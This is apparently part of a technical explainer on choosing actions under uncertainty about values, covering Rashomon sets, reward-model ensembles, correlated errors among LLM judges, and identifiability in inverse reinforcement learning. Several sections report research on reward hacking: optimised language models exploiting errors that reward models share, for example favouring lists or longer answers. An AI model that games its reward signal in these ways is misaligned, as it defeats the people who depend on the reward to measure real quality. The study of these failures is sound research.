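The robot therefore goes to the right room, although both theories favour the left. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can overrule unanimous theories in this way, including expected choiceworthiness with credences that vary by action. They don't consider this a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, most of the largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men.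 The university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

The comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. At Berkeley, the figures for each department were a better guide to how the university treated women than the combined figure was, which suggests that the robot should trust the theories' separate verdicts.

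The reversal also depends on the zero point of each theory's scale. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's ratings does not change what that theory recommends, but it raises the left room's average to 4 and the right room's to 3, so the robot goes left. If the credences were the same for every action, adding a constant to one theory's ratings would never change the choice.

Unreliable calculations are a reason to correct the ratings, not the credences. If a better forecast showed that the blockade would soon end, the insulin would be worth less on both theories. If the left room's rating then fell by more than one point on each, both theories would favour the patient, and the robot could go to the right room.

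## Models that fit the same data and disagree on new cases

In most of the examples so far, somebody wrote down the rival value functions. An agent that learns its values from data can end up with a set that nobody chose, because many functions usually fit the same data about equally well. These functions may agree about familiar options but disagree sharply about new ones.

### Why the data leave several functions standing

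The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many models of the same data often have similar error rates. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) traces the effect to developers' choices, which can be deliberate, conventional or arbitrary. The random seed, a number that controls the random steps in training, is an arbitrary choice. Different choices can produce different models that pass the same tests.

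The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose loss (its average error on the data) is at most ε above the lowest in that class. If the best model is wrong 10 percent of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 11 percent of the time. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which applies the idea to predictions of reoffending, credits the definition to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019).

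D'Amour and colleagues (2022) studied a closely related problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it produces models that do equally well on unseen data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on data from elsewhere. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink matched the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' answers did not match the digits' shapes 26 percent of the time, the same rate as for a classifier that used only colour. More pictures of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

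Decision trees classify cases by a series of simple questions. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025), the trees in a Rashomon set, which fit the data almost equally well, agree on easy cases and disagree on ambiguous ones. Mistakes in the data also tend to enlarge the set, so an agent that learns from careless ratings will face more vetoes.

Choosing ε involves the same trade-off as choosing the angle θ for the orchard robot. If the set is too small, it may leave out the true value function, and if it is too large, poor models can block improvements. No value of ε helps if the true function is outside the class of models the agent considered.

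### How much novelty a known gain can buy

Suppose the planner learns the council's value function from the council's ratings of past projects, and assumes the function is a weighted sum of three features: income, green space and night lighting. Past projects varied widely in income and green space, so the ratings determine those two weights. No past project had lighting, so every lighting weight fits the ratings equally well. Lights by the river might make the path safer or make evenings there less pleasant, and the planner assumes only that the lighting weight lies between −1 and 1.

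A new project gains 1 from income and green space and adds 0.2 units of lighting. Its total gain is between 0.8 and 1.2, so it is an improvement under every admissible function. Another project has the same gain from income and green space but adds 2 units of lighting. Its total gain is between −1 and 3. It is rejected because the gain is negative under every function with a lighting weight below −0.5.

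In general, let g be the known gain, z the amount of the new feature, and B the largest absolute value its weight could have. The lowest possible gain is g − B × |z|, so the strict form of the rule approves the project exactly when |z| is below g/B. The limit on the new feature is therefore proportional to the known gain. Doubling the whole project doubles both g and z, so the decision stays the same. The rule allows none of the new feature in a project with no known gain.

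The rule compares a project's known gain with the combined worst-case loss from all its untested features. If a project has a known gain of 1 and adds 0.2 units of each of ten untested features, with every weight between −1 and 1, those features could together reduce its value by 2. The rule rejects the project, although it would have accepted it with any one of the features alone.

A proposer can also enlarge the allowance by bundling. The project with 2 units of lighting fails alone, but if the town combines it with an unrelated project that has a known gain of 1.5, the worst total is 0.5 and the package passes. Checking whether every function scores the package higher without the lighting doesn't catch this, because some functions assign the lighting a positive value. A stricter agent could require each separable part to pass by itself.

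The limit of 1 was an assumption, because projects without lighting carry no information about it. A Rashomon set can supply a limit if past projects varied at least a little:

1. Suppose the amount of lighting in past projects typically differed from the average by 0.1 units, with no relation to the other features, and the best-fitting weight on lighting is 0.
2. Changing that weight by δ shifts the predicted ratings by about 0.1 × δ, which adds (0.1 × δ)² to the average squared error.
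3. If ε is 0.01, δ can be as large as 1, so the weight can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.
4. If income typically varied by 1 unit, the same ε allows its weight to move by only 0.1.

A weight can thus move by √ε/s, where s is the feature's typical variation in the data. If a feature varied half as much, its weight can move twice as far.

### Reward models that part under optimisation

Developers of chatbots face the same problem with reward models, neural networks that learn to score responses. People compare pairs of responses, and training raises the score of the preferred one relative to the other. Developers then optimise for the score, either by generating n responses and returning the one that scores highest (best-of-n) or by training the language model with reinforcement learning.

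Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far such models agree. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks on general text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human judgments. On familiar data, the 25 models of the largest size for summarising forum posts picked the summary that people preferred 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

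Given two new summaries, two of these models from different pretraining runs chose the same one 78 percent of the time. With 64 summaries, they agreed on the best one 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for models that shared a pretraining run and 1.6 percent by chance. The model that chose the winner scored it 2.2 points above an average summary, while models from other pretraining runs scored it 1.7 points above. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings disagree more, especially when the language model was free to move far from its starting point.

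A natural response is to combine several reward models into an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained five smaller ones on its ratings, each with a different seed. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the ratings to imitate human disagreement. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance among the models' scores.

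With best-of-n and noisy ratings, responses chosen by their average score across the ensemble eventually got worse as n grew, but those chosen by the lowest score any model gave them, or by the variance penalty, did not, even with n as high as 12,500. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75 percent with noisy ratings and up to about 30 percent with clean ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model removed it. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which lowered performance a lot.

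In the experiment, optimisation also moved towards cases where the models disagreed more. With noisy ratings, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on their average, but only by about 20 percent with the variance penalty.

### The lowest score and the unanimity rule

Taking the lowest score is similar to the unanimity rule but can give a different result. Suppose two reward models give the default response scores of 5 and 1, and give a new response scores of 3 and 2. The lowest score rises from 1 to 2, so the lowest-score method selects the new response. The unanimity rule keeps the default, because the first model scores the new response two points lower.

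The scores also have no fixed zero. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of the second model's scores for a prompt fits the data just as well. The scores become 5 and 11 for the default and 3 and 12 for the new response. The lowest score is now 5 for the default and 3 for the new response, so the verdict reverses. Eisenstein and colleagues address this with a training term that pulls the scores for each pair towards zero. Another remedy is to subtract each model's score for the default from its score for the new response, then take the lowest difference. This is the guaranteed gain, and the strict form of the unanimity rule approves a response exactly when it is positive.

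The two methods also treat lotteries differently. The unanimity rule allowed the coin toss between the market and the lane closure, but an agent trained on the lowest score would avoid it, because the lowest gain from either result is −1.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average and the lowest score are two ends of one formula. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the models with low scores, but pays a price β for moving away from equal weights. The resulting score is

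−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score. If β is very large, the adversary leaves the weights equal and the result is the average. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score.

For example, suppose eight of ten models rate a response 1 point above the default and two rate it 2 points below. The average gain is 0.4. The formula gives 0.32 when β is 10 and −0.57 when β is 1, and it turns negative when β falls below about 2.2. With a large enough β, the agent can accept a response that a few models rate below the default, but it must then compare gains and losses across models. The variance penalty approximates this formula but can overshoot. When β is 0.1, the penalized average is −6.8, which is lower than any model's rating.

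The lowest score has done less well in later experiments. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model, in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

| Reward models used to choose | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 88.3% |

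Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also found that five judges chose better answers to maths problems than one, but that no way of combining their scores clearly beat the plain average. The test used only 120 problems and a language model that rarely found the right answer. Hahami and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score discards what the other models contribute, which matters most when the ensemble is small or its members are alike. The lowest score is still the right choice for an agent that needs the unanimity rule's guarantee, but it reduces average performance somewhat.

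Caution might also backfire by increasing reward hacking. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a language model on human preferences with three strengths of penalty for departing from its starting point, then optimised each version against the average of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. This is weak evidence. Three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the measure sums a gap that was negative for most of the training, the opposite of reward hacking. The proposed cause, that cautious training makes responses less varied, barely showed up in the measurements. The experiment also tested caution in training the language model, not giving each reward model a veto.

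### When every model makes the same mistake

The main weakness of ensembles is that models built in similar ways make similar mistakes, so they can agree and still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found several examples after reinforcement learning. About half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. The individual reward models gave higher scores to these patterns, so the ensemble did not prevent them.

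In the linear example, training five models is like drawing five weights for lighting. If the training procedure always produces weights between 0.5 and 1, all five models predict a gain of at least 2 from the project with 2 units of lighting. But the ratings also allow a weight of −1, which none of the five models has, and if that is the true weight, the project causes a loss of 1. An ensemble is a small and possibly unrepresentative sample from the Rashomon set, so unanimity among its members is much weaker than unanimity across the whole set.

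Taking the lowest score doesn't correct an error that all the models share. Suppose each model's error is a shared part plus a private part. The lowest score is then the true gain, plus the shared error, plus the lowest private error. If a long answer is really 1 point worse than the default, the shared error overrates it by 2 points, and private errors are at most 0.3 in size, the lowest score is at least 0.7, so every model endorses the worse answer.

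Afrin and Shihab prove that looking at the scores more closely doesn't help either. If we add some amount to the true quality of each response and subtract the same amount from the shared error, all the scores stay the same, and so does every disagreement between models. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether long answers are better or every model overrates them.

Optimisation makes the problem worse because it selects responses with large errors. If the shared errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest among 100 candidate responses averages at most about 1.5, and among 10,000 at most about 2.1. Adding models to the ensemble reduces only the private errors.

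An outside check is necessary but can mislead. If researchers use one stronger judge as a stand-in for the truth, that judge's mistakes look like errors that all the models share. Two stand-ins with independent errors would remove this effect, but such pairs are hard to find. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the rankings of two outside judges had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

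Current language models that act as judges often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges which of two responses was better. The judges were five open-weight models, each used with two styles of prompt, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges. The ten judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when they all agreed.

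The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Vetoes can still be useful when majority voting fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a rule that acts only on unanimous answers would have been wrong on at most 1.6 percent. It would also have given no answer whenever the models disagreed. These questions were not chosen to fool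 the models, whereas an optimiser would search for questions on which they all agree on a wrong answer.

### What kinds of diversity help

Changing only the random seed late in training adds little independence. Hossain and colleagues found that a second copy of a judge, trained with a different seed, added the equivalent of 0.11 independent judges. Varying the prompt style had no measurable effect on how many errors the judges shared. Changing the pretraining seed has a larger effect, as the table of win rates shows, but pretraining several large models is expensive.

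Mixing stronger and weaker judges added more independence. Errors of the most capable models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one set of questions. This didn't always make the majority more accurate. On that set, the mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the three frontier models from different companies were right 93.3 percent of the time. On a set of questions about safety, the mixed group did best. Under the unanimity rule, weaker judges would also mistakenly veto some improvements.

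Developers can train models to disagree, but disagreement is useful only if it reflects real gaps in the evidence. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), rewarding models for differing from one another raised the spread of their predictions by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the individual models became worse, which cancelled 93 to 106 percent of the added spread.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that many trees in a Rashomon set classify every case the same way, so counting their votes separately exaggerates agreement. They keep one tree from each such group. Duplicates don't change the result of the unanimity rule, but it would be a mistake to count them as extra evidence that the set is complete.

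Another approach penalises unfamiliar responses directly instead of relying on disagreement between models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. The penalised reward has nearly the same form as the linear rule, in which the lowest gain is the known gain minus a constant times the amount of novelty.

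They tested it with a small language model and up to 512 candidate answers per problem. On school maths problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. With the penalty it was 81.1 percent. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, where the penalty network had seen no examples, accuracy with 512 candidates was 1.7 percent with the reward model alone, 11.0 percent with both and 22.1 percent with the penalty alone, so using the reward model lowered accuracy there even when the penalty corrected it.

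The penalty can catch a mistake that every reward model shares if the mistake occurs on unusual responses, but not if it is a preference for something common, such as slightly longer answers. It also lowers the score of good responses that are new.

Khanzadeh and colleagues suggest testing the agreement on a few random cases, a safeguard that takes less work. Their method certifies that all the remaining candidate explanations of a classifier agree about a range of edits to an image. Every certificate held when the correct explanation was among the candidates. When the classifier worked in a way that none of the candidates allowed for, some certificates were wrong without any sign of it, and checking twenty random edits exposed 69 percent of them.

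## Whether more evidence narrows the set

An agent whose evidence fits many value functions can respond to a veto by collecting more evidence. In reinforcement learning, the feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the evidence so far. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of evidence as a constraint on this set. If a person prefers one episode to another, the constraint keeps only the reward functions that give the first episode at least as much total reward as the second. If a person demonstrates a task and the agent assumes nobody could do it better, the constraint keeps only those under which no other policy scores higher than the person's.

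The feasible set contains the value functions that satisfy all of these constraints. In this plain form, unlike a Rashomon set, it excludes functions that violate a constraint even slightly. A new constraint can only remove functions, so apart from the exception for ties, the unanimity rule approves at least as many options as before.

### Three questions about income and quiet

Suppose the town council's value function is a weighted sum of income and quiet. The planner knows that the council values income, but not whether it likes or dislikes quiet, or how strongly. We can draw the two weights as an arrow, with income on the horizontal axis and quiet on the vertical. The arrow can point anywhere to the right of vertical, an arc of 180 degrees.

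A change in income and quiet can also be drawn as an arrow, so the 90-degree test for gradients applies to it. If the possible weights span an arc of *a* degrees, the directions that are improvements under all of them span 180 − *a* degrees.

Each question offers the council a choice between two options, and the answer cuts the arc of weights in two. The planner picks questions that cut it in the middle:

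| Question to the council | Answer | Worth of a unit of quiet, in units of income | Arc of possible weights | Arc of approved directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | anything | 180° | 0° |
| More quiet for the same income? | yes | 0 or more | 90° | 90° |
| One unit of quiet for one unit of income? | yes | 1 or more | 45° | 135° |
| One unit of quiet for 2.4 units of income? | no | 1 to 2.4 | 22.5° | 157.5° |

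If the planner knew the weights exactly, the approved directions would span 180 degrees, so three answers achieve most of what is possible. A badly chosen question achieves much less. If the second question had been whether the council would give up 100 units of income for one unit of quiet, a refusal would have removed only about half a degree from the range of possible weights.

The planner can approve exactly the changes it can build by scaling and adding changes the council has already endorsed, as in Nau's cone of preferred directions. The council has endorsed gains on both income and quiet, so the planner can approve the orchard without asking about it. The third answer shows only that 2.4 units of income make up for one unit of quiet. The houses lose 3 on quiet, so they would have to gain 7.2 on income to be approved, and they gain only 4.

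The houses are an improvement if a unit of quiet is worth less than 4/3 units of income, but the three answers don't determine whether it is. One direct question about the houses would settle this. Halving the arc makes more sense when the planner doesn't know which decisions will come up.

With more features, a few answers from the council cover a smaller share of the possible changes. If there are ten features and the council has endorsed only nine changes, every approved change is a combination of those nine, and a random change will almost never be such a combination.

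### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The reward function is only partially identifiable if several candidates would remain even with unlimited data. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out how much of the reward function remains undetermined. They assume that the person picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best one, and that the observer knows exactly how often the person picks each action.

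With S states and A actions, a reward function consists of S × A numbers. The action frequencies in each state add up to 1, so they provide only S × (A − 1) independent facts and leave one number per state free. With 512 states and four actions, 512 of the 2,048 numbers remain free.

The gap exists because a person may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. Potential shaping moves reward between the present and the future. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the weight of the next step relative to this one.

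For example, suppose the orchard robot starts in a shed, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for the orchard and 0 for the shed. Shaping then gives a bonus of 9 for entering the orchard, a penalty of 1 for each further hour there, and a penalty of 10 for leaving. If the robot enters and stays, the discounted penalties add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which cancels the bonus. If it leaves an hour after entering, the discounted penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which also cancels it. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The agent can therefore keep every shaped version in the set without causing a veto.

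Other ambiguities are harmless until the environment changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Suppose the robot's hose works half the time and bursts half the time. One candidate gives 3 when the hose works and 1 when it bursts, and another gives −6 and 10. Both average 2, so they rank all policies the same way, and the planner could not learn which is right from any demonstration with this hose. But with a new hose that always works, watering is worth 3 under the first candidate and −6 under the second.

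Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen to any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. For any average reward, some reward function that fits all the old behaviour gives such an action that average in the new environment. The unanimity rule would therefore block any change in how often the robot takes these actions.

The planner could solve this by asking people to compare a short episode in which the hose works with one in which it bursts. Unlimited comparisons of short episodes would determine every reward except those for events that cannot happen. This result relies on people making more mistakes when two episodes are closer in value, because answers without mistakes would reveal only the order of the episodes. Under the usual model, someone who picks the better episode 73 percent of the time values it 1 unit more, and someone who picks it 88 percent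 of the time values it 2 units more.

If the agent assumes that a demonstrator behaves optimally, the demonstrated policy is optimal under every feasible reward function. In the same environment, the rule may then allow changes towards that policy, but never an improvement on it.

### When people may be irrational

All these results assume something about how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward, so watching the person in more environments doesn't narrow the set of possible reward functions.

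Occam's razor would favor the simplest explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations include absurd ones:

- The person has no goals and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they are doing, but always picks the worst action.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior has a counterpart that is about equally simple, in which the person has the opposite reward function and acts to minimize it.

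These explanations have different effects on the unanimity rule. If a person has no goals, their reward function rates all options equally and never blocks a change under the weak form. If they want exactly what they are doing, their reward function blocks every departure from their current behaviour. A reward function and its negative assign opposite signs to every change that affects them, so if the set contains both, the rule approves no such change.

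Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions", which nobody can derive from observation alone. A weak assumption, that people do better by their own values than they would by acting at random, is enough to rule out the mirror image but not the perfectly rational person. The agent therefore also needs some account of when people make mistakes. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share assumptions of this kind.

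### Evidence from several people and places

Suppose two gardeners have the same reward function, but only one is patient. If only the patient one prunes, they probably value pruning for next year's fruit. If both prune equally often, they probably enjoy it. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two people with different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies their shared reward function up to a constant, unless no reward function fits them both.

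Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. In a 100-square grid where moves sometimes go astray, two experts were enough to meet the condition if they faced different amounts of randomness or had different discount rates.

They also show that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function when part of the environment, such as the weather, is outside anyone's control. A reward function that adds 5 for every rainy day leads to the same behaviour as one that doesn't. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't change the weather either.

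In a grid with wind, four experts who had faced different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind patterns, although the reward function remained ambiguous. The set doesn't have to shrink to one function, as long as its members agree about the options the agent faces.

Imperfect demonstrators can also narrow the set. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines a feasible set for a demonstrator whose shortfall from the best possible result lies in a known range. Suppose an expert gardener always waters, so watering is at least as good as pruning or waiting. A second gardener always prunes and falls short of the best result by at most 1 point an hour. An apprentice always waits and falls short by at least 1 point an hour. Pruning is then worth at least as much as waiting, so the weak form of the rule can approve pruning instead of waiting, even though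 nobody compared the two.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding sub-optimal demonstrators to an optimal one can greatly reduce ambiguity about the reward function. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used only sub-optimal demonstrators. Each knew how to use just one of the 20 teleporting portals in a grid. The truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward function by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that fits one reward function to all the data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

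The method needs an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. If a limit is too strict, the set excludes the true reward function and the rule's guarantee fails. When the real limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

Finding the whole feasible set is also impractical in large environments, because the data required grows with the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues instead take one reward function at a time and measure how close the demonstrator comes to the best possible result under it.

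### Questions aimed at the gaps

Demonstrations can mislead a robot about features the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was busy keeping the cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks about relevant features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because features that people control carefully vary little.

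In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot ask people to choose between two movements. Before the first question, the robot discarded what it had concluded about the neglected features, which widened its range of possible weights for them. It then picked the questions it expected to reduce its uncertainty most.

In simulations, this method recovered an average of 13.0 percent more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 percent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature to focus on improved the results further. But in some simulations, focusing on a single feature eventually made the results worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others.

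### How much evidence a decision needs

Lazzati and Metelli measure the "uninformativeness" of evidence for a particular decision. For each possible choice, they find the largest loss under any feasible reward function, and the smallest of these losses is the uninformativeness. For estimates of how much better one policy is than another, the midpoint of the feasible range has the smallest worst-case loss, and the uninformativeness is half the width of the range.

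In their example, Alice prefers one driving policy to another by 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible values run from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is 0.20, with an uninformativeness of 0.82. The strict unanimity rule approves a change exactly when the safest estimate exceeds the uninformativeness, so it would reject the policy Alice prefers.

The same evidence can be enough for one decision and not for another. If we fix the length of the weight arrow at 1, then after the council's three answers the orchard's gain lies between 2.12 and 2.24, with an uninformativeness of 0.06. The gain from the houses lies between −1.24 and 0.71, with an uninformativeness of 0.97.

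### Evidence that widens or empties the set

Constraints can only shrink the set, but the agent may discover that it had too few candidates. When the planner learns about the yearly fair, the value functions need a third weight for it. None of the changes the council has endorsed involves the fair, so the rule blocks any plan that affects it until the planner asks the council.

The old answers may also support weaker conclusions than they seemed to. If the option with one more unit of quiet also gave the fair one more unit of space, the council's second answer shows only that the two units together are worth at least one unit of income.

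Contradictory answers can leave the set empty. If the council says in spring that it would gladly give up a unit of income for a unit of quiet, and in autumn that it would much rather keep the income, no fixed weights fit both answers. The strict form of the rule then fails badly by approving every option, because there is no function left to rule any out. The weak form approves nothing, because it requires at least one function that rates the option higher.

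Each well-chosen question discards half of the arc, so a single wrong answer permanently discards the true weights, and it can do so without causing a contradiction. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the true weights remain after three questions with probability 73 percent and after ten with probability 35 percent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the 73 percent to 92 percent, provided the mistakes are independent.

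Sets of probabilities differ from sets of weights in that learning a new fact can widen the range of probabilities for an event. Suppose one of two fields is waterlogged and the planner has no idea which, so every probability from 0 to 1 that it is the north field is admissible. Draining the wet field gains 3 and draining the dry one loses 1. If a coin toss picks the field, the chance of picking the wet one is one half under every admissible probability. The expected gain is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the rule allows the plan.

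Now the coin picks the north field. If p is the chance that this field is wet, the expected gain is 4p − 1, which ranges from −1 to 3, so the rule blocks the drainage. The same happens if the coin picks the south field. The toss is no evidence about which field is wet, but it widens the chance of a match from exactly one half to anything between 0 and 1.

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) says of a similar two-coin example that the first range seems too precise, the second too imprecise, or both. The result also depends on how the agent updates its probabilities. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes the opposite problem, contraction, in which the range narrows no matter what the agent learns, as if knowledge came from nowhere.

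Because of dilation, free information can leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Before the toss, the drainage plan had an expected gain of 1 under every admissible function, but an agent that reconsiders after the toss always does nothing. The town can avoid this by committing to the plan before the toss, as it had to with the market and the lane closure.
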